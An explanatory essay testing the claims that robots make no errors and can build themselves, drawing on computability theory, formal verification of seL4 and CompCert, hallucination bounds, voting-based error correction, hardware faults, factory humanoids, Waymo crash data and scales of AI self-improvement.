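# Are robots free of error, and can they build themselves? The evidence on machine reliability and on AI that designs or improves AI

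## What the two claims say, and how an AI model is built

Many people believe that engineers program robots to make no errors, and that robots can build themselves. In engineering, a robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under computer control, such as a welding arm in a car plant or a vacuum cleaner that maps a flat. Most systems that the public knows as artificial intelligence (AI) are not robots. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, are software that runs in data centres. People hold both beliefs about robots and AI software alike, and much of the recent evidence on self-building concerns the software.

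### What "no error" can mean

The claim that robots are free of error can mean at least four things. One is that the machine carries out each instruction exactly as written. Another is that its program is correct, meaning that it does what its specification (the statement of what the system should do) requires. A third is that the specification itself is right, so a machine that meets it does what people wanted. A fourth is that the machine never fails in use, even when parts wear out, the power is cut or something unforeseen happens.

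A household thermostat can be free of error in one sense but not in another. Suppose a thermostat mounted just above a radiator switches the heating off when its sensor reads 21 °C. The air at the sensor warms up first, so the heating goes off while the rest of the room is still cold. The thermostat has followed every instruction and its program has no bug, but the household doesn't get the warm room it wanted because the rule depends only on the temperature at the sensor.

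Computers follow instructions extremely exactly, which makes the belief that robots are free of error plausible, but they follow a programmer's mistakes just as exactly. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program is correct, but only in the sense that it meets a written specification. Engineers treat freedom from failure in use as a matter of degree and measure it as reliability, the probability that a system does what its specification requires over a stated time or number of tasks.

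Psychologists call the expectation that machines work almost perfectly the "perfect automation schema". Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to detect it in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. They proposed that the schema has two components, high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the latter being roughly the view that an automated system either works or is worthless. Researchers had already suggested that people who hold the schema lose more trust than others when they meet an error. Trust often drops steeply after a failure and can take many further interactions to recover.

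It is less clear whether people judge machines by a stricter standard than human advisers. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported the schema but newer research contradicts it. To resolve the conflict, they ran an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task and told different participants that their advice came from an AI, an expert or a novice. The schema is therefore a reasonable guess at why some people believe the no-error claim, but it does not establish how many do.

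### Programmed machines and trained ones

"Programmed" describes a conventional industrial robot well. An engineer guides the arm through a series of positions or types them in, then sets the speed between them and when the gripper closes. The controller replays the sequence, so every movement follows settings that a person chose. If the arm welds the wrong spot, a technician can check the program, the hardware and the position of the part.

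A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values from data. Engineers write the code that runs the training and, later, the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that gives the finished model its tools, memory and instructions. But none of that code states how the model should answer, for example, a question about tax law, so an engineer who dislikes the answer has no rule to correct. She can change the instructions, or change the data or the scoring and train again. Then she has to test whether the change worked and whether it broke something else.

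So "programmed to make no errors" misdescribes a trained model in two ways. People did not program its behaviour, and training pushes it towards a good average score over many examples, which it can reach while still making many individual mistakes.

Some robots are also trained. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programmed robots from robots with a learned policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. A robot with a learned policy can practise picking up objects, and its failed grasps become data for the next round of training.

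### From data to release

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, staff first collect text, computer code, images and other material, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats these steps over an enormous quantity of text.

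A model fresh from pretraining continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scorer rates the attempts. The scorer may be a set of tests for code, a checker of mathematical answers, or a second model that imitates human preferences. The training program makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators then test the model for ability and for dangerous skills, and the company decides whether to release it. After release, engineers keep the service running and collect the problems users run into, which inform work on the next model.

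This outline hides most of the labour. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts a full inventory. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database, widely used by economists, of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks they involve. Its entry for computer research scientists was too vague for the purpose, so Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the list to the company's own staff, glosses them as follows:

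- decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources
- design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- build: code and datasets
- run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving the model to users
- analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each stage of making a model involves all of these. For pretraining, a team decides how much compute (processing capacity) to use, designs the network and the mixture of data, and builds the dataset and the training code. Team members then run the job, which can include monitoring it, catching faults and recovering from them, while others keep the cluster of machines working. They analyse the results and report them to the people who choose the next step. Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps with different tasks and scorers. Epoch AI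 considered sorting its list by pretraining, later training and use, but decided against it partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear under every heading.

Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 0, nobody uses AI for the task. At 1, AI is an occasional convenience. At 2, it speeds up parts of the work, while a person mostly leads and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

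A model is the product of the whole research cycle, so the claim that AI can build itself has to be checked against every stage. OpenAI observes that a failure at any stage can constrain the entire cycle, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort as others are automated. An AI that writes excellent code has taken over much of the "build" stage but perhaps none of the "decide" stage.

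AI entered the development cycle by helping to write code. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that the company's staff wrote their own code between 2021 and 2023. Over the next two years, they copied short snippets from early chatbots into their editors. From 2025, coding agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. Estimating how much of the work agents now do requires company measurements, but OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

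### What "build themselves" can mean

Robots build themselves in the weakest sense when robots on an assembly line put together other robots. People designed both the line and the product, and the new robots can be no better than their design. Self-replication requires more, because a machine must make a copy of itself that can also copy itself. This still doesn't imply improvement, since the thousandth copy may have the same flaws as the original.

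A program can edit its own code without getting better at anything. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a classification of self-modifying systems in 2015, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. The lowest level of the classification is self-modification that need not improve the program, as in a polymorphic computer virus, which rewrites itself, typically to escape detection.

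Improving one component of an AI produces a real but limited gain. In neural architecture search, a program tries many layouts for a neural network and keeps the ones that score best. The network improves, but the search procedure stays as people wrote it. Yampolskiy classifies this as "weak" recursive self-improvement, from which he expects diminishing returns, and reserves "strong" for systems that improve their own ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

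Training a successor under human direction covers far more of the cycle. AI agents write much of the code, prepare data and run experiments for the next model, while people choose the aims and approve the results. If this process repeated without human direction, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines it as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which in turn creates an even better one, and so on.

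The word "self" is misleading here. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it means only that the process feeds back into itself, and does not imply that the machine has a self. One program does not have to rewrite its own code, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. It also points out that the loop can run through a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The loop's defining feature is that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and more AI participation alone does not demonstrate that.

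Common usage blurs these differences. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes revising an answer, training on self-generated data and conducting AI research among the ways AI takes part in its own improvement. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) stresses the difference between improving components under human direction and setting up a process that sustains itself. It draws a comparison with biology, where scientists have spent seventy years trying to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry and have produced many of the parts but not a living system. The comparison is a good reason not to judge progress by counting parts, but it doesn't show how long the whole will take in AI, where researchers can copy and rerun experiments far more cheaply than in a wet laboratory.

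Han and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x stand for what a robot has learned, D for its experience and φ for the "improver", the procedures that select experience, score it and update the robot. One round of learning is then

xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

where U is the update. In ordinary learning φ never changes. Recursion needs another equation,

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

in which the system revises its own improver, by a revision step R, and uses the new version in the next round. Suppose a robot practises grasping and succeeds more often. That is a gain in capability. If it also notices that its data contain too few slips, changes how it samples its practice and keeps the change, it has revised the process. Whether the revision was any good remains open until somebody trains robots from the same starting point, with the same resources, under the old procedure and the new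 one, and compares the results.

Retraining with an existing tool does not count as such a revision. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) requires a change to the mechanism itself, such as its objective, update rule or curriculum, and the system must keep that change for later rounds of improvement.

### The five levels in "The Last AI Built by Humans"

The best-known recent scale comes from Duan and colleagues, a group of researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other Chinese institutions. Their preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, appeared on 10 September 2026, and Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that it has not undergone peer review. The levels grade how much of the improvement process the AI controls. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and the summary in *Verification and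 Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) together give this picture:

1. Execution: the AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed.
2. Strategy: it chooses how to upgrade itself.
3. Experience: it determines what new information or experience it needs.
4. Deployment: it adapts to changes after people have put it to use.
5. Inherited mechanisms: it lastingly refines the methods for improving AI.

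An improvement has to outlast the single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own reply does not qualify.

Robots that assemble or copy robots have no place on this scale, because nothing in them improves. Neural architecture search fits the execution level. The level for training a successor under human direction depends on whether people or the AI choose the method and the data. Only the top level matches recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote control programs for a simulated two-armed robot, ran them, diagnosed the failures and repaired the code. The paper places this repair loop at the execution, strategy and experience levels but does not claim the highest level, because the agent's own weights, prompts, tools and diagnostic procedure stayed fixed.

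A high level also doesn't guarantee quality. An AI could control every part of its own improvement and still get worse, which is why *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* calls for separate records of how good the successors are. According to CNA, Duan and colleagues give no timetable for recursive self-improvement. They see a relatively clear path in software engineering and steeper hurdles in robotics, so the self-building claim is weakest for robots, the machines it names.

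## What can be proved about machines that make no errors

In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, the mathematician Alan Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The Automatic Computing Engine was an electronic computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory.

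Turing was answering an objection based on a result in logic. Logicians had shown that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine that makes no errors must leave some formulae unanswered. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision about any formula eventually. Turing replied that this comparison is unfair to the machine, because mathematicians blunder when they try new techniques, and other people overlook the blunders and give them another chance. A machine that may also give occasional wrong answers can answer every time. The theorems rule out a machine that always answers and is never wrong, but Turing added that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes.

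Turing's remark is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. A machine can still be right every time at some tasks, such as adding two small whole numbers. The step from a theorem about formulae to a statement about intelligence is also informal, and Turing claimed only that the theorems say "almost exactly that".

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns whether programs stop. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and simply running one doesn't always settle which kind it is, since a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to decide the matter for any program and any input. Turing's work of 1936 led to a short proof that no program can do this:

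1. Suppose somebody has written such a program, H. Given any program and any input, H always returns the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the verdict is "stops", D enters an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs for ever", D stops at once.
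3. Now give D its own text. If H returns "stops", D loops. If H returns "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result to nearly everything a user might want to know about a program's behaviour. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it doubles whatever number it receives. To find out whether some program P stops on some input, an engineer could write a new program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then returns twice the number it received. The new program doubles numbers if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs for ever. Checking the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, including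 meeting a given specification.

So no single checker can take every program and always determine correctly whether it is free of error. But a checker may return "don't know" for hard cases, or take only programs written in a restricted style. A person may also prove that a particular program is correct, which is easy if the program consists only of the instruction "return 2n". Strictly, the theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. An exhaustive check of a real computer would eventually end, but this is little help in practice because a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states.

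### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Formal verification uses this freedom to prove that a particular program meets its specification. People construct the proof, usually with the help of software, and a checking program confirms every step.

One of the most thorough examples is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory and devices. According to the seL4 project, the proofs show that the kernel's source code, written in C, behaves exactly as its specification states. In some configurations, further proofs extend this guarantee to the binary code that the processor runs. Others show that one application cannot change another's data without authorisation. Together the proofs rule out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory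 allotted to it.

The project finished the proof of functional correctness in 2009 and reports no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use since then. In that time, the developers did find defects in configurations they had not verified, such as the one for several processor cores, and small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own record, but the contrast is informative because both kinds of code come from the same project and are tested frequently.

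Outside testing offers a comparison for CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Researchers give the same program to several compilers and run the compiled versions. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

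CompCert did far better than the other compilers. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, writes that the team found some problems in it, but no code-generation bugs in the latest version when they finished the paper. The team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stage, which typically rearranges the program to make it faster, but the team found none of these in CompCert. The seL4 project quotes these findings as evidence for the value of proof. The test was a hard one, though random testing can't show that no bugs remain.

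### What the proofs assume

A proof about a program holds only if its assumptions do. For the kernel, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually complete list, which includes:

- **Hardware.** The processor works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.
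- **Unverified code.** About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People have reviewed this code by hand.
- **Other devices.** No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
- **Leaks of information.** The proof of confidentiality covers only the channels in the model. It leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.
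- **The logic and the proof checker.** The axioms are consistent and the software has checked the proof correctly. The developers consider a failure here much less likely than one in the items above.

The developers argue that such a list of assumptions is a strength, because people can examine a few specific things instead of thousands of lines of code. They think further proofs could in theory remove all the listed assumptions about low-level code. But some assumption about the physical world will always remain, and only methods other than proof can test it.

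The specification needs a separate check. The thermostat above the radiator would pass a formal verification of its rule, but the room would still be cold. The seL4 project tests even verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel does what its developers intended, which may differ from what they specified. Regehr points out that confidence in CompCert similarly depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

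### Why a trained model has no complete specification

The developers of a kernel can write down what every operation should do, but nobody can do the same for a chatbot. "Answer questions truthfully and helpfully" is an aim, and to turn it into a specification, somebody would have to define the acceptable replies to every possible question. That definition would need to contain the facts about the world and what each user meant.

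*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last difficulty. A user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model replies about mobile phones. Neither the question nor the reply shows that the user meant land lines, so no rule based only on those two texts could detect the error.

Engineers can still prove narrow properties of some trained networks, such as that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not change the label the network gives it. They can also verify the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that blocks certain commands. Neither kind of proof shows that the model's answers are true.

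To prove things about a model's errors, theorists start with a simplified definition of error. *Innovation* (2026) describes one that Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would then make an error whenever it produced a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This definition is precise enough for theorems, but it isn't what users mean by an error.

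### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, use a more flexible definition in their 2025 paper. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, without specifying how to tell them apart. They call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. In May 2025, for example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

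Their argument links producing statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the labeller if one accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Let m be the share of items that this labeller gets wrong, and e the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then

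e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text.

The bound follows from counting the labeller's mistakes. The labeller wrongly accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, those errors must make up more than a tenth of the model's output. It wrongly rejects a valid statement if the model gives that statement a probability at or below this threshold. In a calibrated model, the share of training text at or below the threshold equals the share of the model's output at or below it. Valid statements account for only a small part of that output, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding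 these errors to those above the threshold gives the bound, and the factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

If a model mislabels 10% of the items and the two correction terms are negligible, it must produce errors at least 20% of the time. The correction |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, where each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know".

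Birthdays are also hard to learn, because a person's name gives no clue to the date. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The derivation uses a statistical method of Turing's that estimates how much remains unseen from the number of things seen only once.

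A better model can fix other errors, such as miscounting letters, though it still can't work out a birthday that its data don't contain. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably found one.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so real error rates are probably higher. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the model is calibrated. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, because a model whose probabilities above the threshold are too high or too low overall could reduce its training penalty by rescaling them. Later training can undo this. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

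For this reason the paper says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, those fresh from pretraining. It gives the example of a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which would never hallucinate because it would reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would also be useless for most of what people ask. As in Turing's lecture, a system can avoid wrong answers if it may decline to answer.

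Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models would decline to answer more often if the tests developers use to compare them didn't reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess improves the score on average only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. This would reward a model for recognising what it doesn't know, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts.

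### Errors over many steps

Abstaining is less useful in a long task, because a missing step can stop the work just as a wrong one can. If every step has to be right and the steps fail independently, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of completing 1,000 is about 0.004%. To complete 1,000 steps with 99% probability, a system needs a success rate of about 99.999% per step, or one error in 100,000.

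Redundancy can supply the missing reliability. Suppose a system tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. If each try has an error rate of 1%, the majority is wrong only when at least two tries are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This slightly overstates the risk, since two wrong tries may disagree with each other. Five tries reduce the error to about 0.001%:

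| Tries per step | Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake on every try at one step in 1,000, the error rate can't fall below 0.1% however many votes the system collects. In his 1947 lecture, Turing made a related point about estimating a calculation's error by repeating it with the rounding varied at random. He thought such estimates left much in doubt and could help the human analyst but not replace him. Mistakes can also do less harm in real tasks than in the table, since a worker who notices one can often go back and correct it.

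### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading large language models (LLMs) that had to produce the whole sequence usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and their success rate then dropped to zero.

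The team's system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call to the model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The system calls the model repeatedly for the same step until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single try is right with probability p, above one half, and all the wrong tries agree on one rival answer (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

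1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If one try in 1,000 is wrong, the system would finish the whole puzzle without an error only about 35% of the time with a lead of two votes. A lead of three would raise that to about 99.9%. At this error rate, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead only one vote larger. Small steps are essential because, if each call had to produce many moves, two tries would seldom agree on all of them, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

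MAKER also discards suspicious replies, meaning those that reach 750 tokens or break the required format, and prompts the model again. The researchers had noticed that replies longer than about 700 tokens were often confused, and that the error rate rose to around 10%.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model, and required an answer to lead by three votes. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Some calls to the model went wrong, but the voting corrected them. This resembles the error correction that lets computers store data reliably in imperfect memory.

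The mistakes were not fully independent, though. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these double failures. One step needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies that the paper prints for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and so moved the wrong disk. The right answer eventually won, but voting would have failed on a step where the model made the same mistake more than half the time.

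The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to plan. They knew the correct answer to every step in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the model and the number of votes before the full run. The steps are nearly identical, a short list describes the whole position, and the system can compare two answers symbol by symbol. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out instructions for a very long time, and they leave planning to later work.

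Few jobs other than puzzles come already divided into steps like these. A lawyer's five drafts of a contract clause will rarely match word for word, so a person or another model has to judge which of them agree, and that judgement can be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues began to address the problem with a version in which the model itself splits up the task and votes on how to do so. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly with enough votes and was 95% accurate on six-digit numbers. They consider it an open question whether some important problems can't be broken down this way, or would take too much computation to break down.

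## How often computers, robots and AI models fail

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. It nearly always does, and most hardware faults are easy to notice because the machine crashes or a memory check detects a changed bit. But engineers at large data centres have found processors that occasionally return a wrong result without warning, which they call silent data corruption.

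### Silent errors in data centres

A modern processor has many cores, each of which executes instructions. Google's engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) that they had found a few defective cores in every several thousand machines. These cores had passed the manufacturer's tests and did most of their work correctly, but got particular operations wrong. One core made a mistake when it encrypted data and the reverse mistake when it decrypted it, so the fault stayed hidden until another core tried to decrypt the data and produced gibberish.

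Dixit and colleagues reported similar faults at Facebook in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). When one core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, it returned 0 instead of 156. A program that used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and lost them. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly one machine in a thousand. Both companies' figures count defective parts rather than wrong answers, so neither is an error rate per calculation.

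Rare faults become routine when a large AI model is trained, because thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, logged 466 interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Staff had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The individual parts were still quite reliable, since at that rate a job on a single GPU would stop unexpectedly about once in five or six years. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff.

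*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) notes that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption. That count includes only detected errors. To study the effects of undetected ones, the paper compares training on machines that a production data centre had flagged as unhealthy with training on healthy machines. The disturbances to individual calculations were mostly small, but they could lead the model to different final weights and sometimes caused sudden jumps in the training loss.

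Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults during a model's pretraining. The damage depended on which bit they corrupted, in which function and at which stage. The position of the bit matters because computers store most of a model's numbers in a form of scientific notation. An error in the last digit hardly changes the number, while an error in the exponent can make it many orders of magnitude larger.

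### Repeatability and task success in robots

A robot can fail in all the ways a computer can, and its moving parts and changing environment can cause further failures. The precision figure on an industrial arm's data sheet covers few of these failures. It usually refers to repeatability, which is how closely the arm returns to the same point. Under the international standard ISO 9283, a tester sends the arm to one position thirty times and measures how far each stop is from the average stopping point. The repeatability is the mean of these distances plus three times their standard deviation, and for many arms it is a few hundredths of a millimetre.

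A robot arm that always stops two millimetres to the left of the programmed point has good repeatability but poor accuracy. An arm that replays fixed positions will miss the parts if somebody has moved the box, however repeatable its movements are. Task success is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the job, and it depends on the parts, the lighting, the gripper and the software as well as the arm.

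Humanoid robots are meant for work where positions vary, so their task success matters more than their repeatability. One of the few factory deployments with public figures was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 robots took part in the eleven-month pilot. They picked sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the manufacturer's own totals of more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars.

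The robots had to place each part within 5 millimetres in about two seconds, and to complete a cycle of three parts in 84 seconds. Figure AI aimed for the robots to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and for no one to have to pause or reset a robot during a shift. The company's account doesn't give the rates the robots achieved. The company reported that hardware failures were minimal and that the forearm failed most often, because it packs three joints, electronics and moving cables into a small, hot space. Figure AI removed one circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist in the next model.

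Ninety thousand parts at three per cycle make 30,000 cycles, or about 240 in each ten-hour shift. A robot that only just met the target of a 99% success rate would fail in two or three cycles per shift, and in about 300 over the whole deployment. The pilot shows that humanoid robots can do useful factory work for months, but the published figures are too incomplete to establish how reliably they do it. *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, published by Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, reports that BMW later planned to have the robot's successor, Figure 03, sort parts in logistics.

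### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much better failure record, partly because US law requires their operators to report crashes. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Through December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
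|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |

The results have held up as the mileage has grown. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven 270 million miles through June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

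The benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, because busier streets have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that drivers don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 73%. The other two rows of the table show large differences without any such correction, so the result doesn't depend on it.

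The comparison has other limits that are harder to remove. The benchmark describes the average driver, including drunk and distracted people, and a sober, attentive driver would do better. The benchmark also varies greatly by city. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but its advantage over human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 64% in Los Angeles, because the human rate is three times as high in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed, but that analysts have noted the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans die in crashes about once per 100 million miles of driving, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's whole mileage.

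Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets, though they are clearly not free of error. The rate of 0.71 per million miles amounts to about 120 injury crashes by the end of 2025. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so other drivers caused some of these, but its software recalls concern mistakes by the cars themselves. In a software recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually corrects it with an over-the-air update.

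In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 cases, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said that the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers and that their behaviour around school buses should be better. Passing a stopped bus seldom ends in a crash, so these violations hardly affect the crash statistics.

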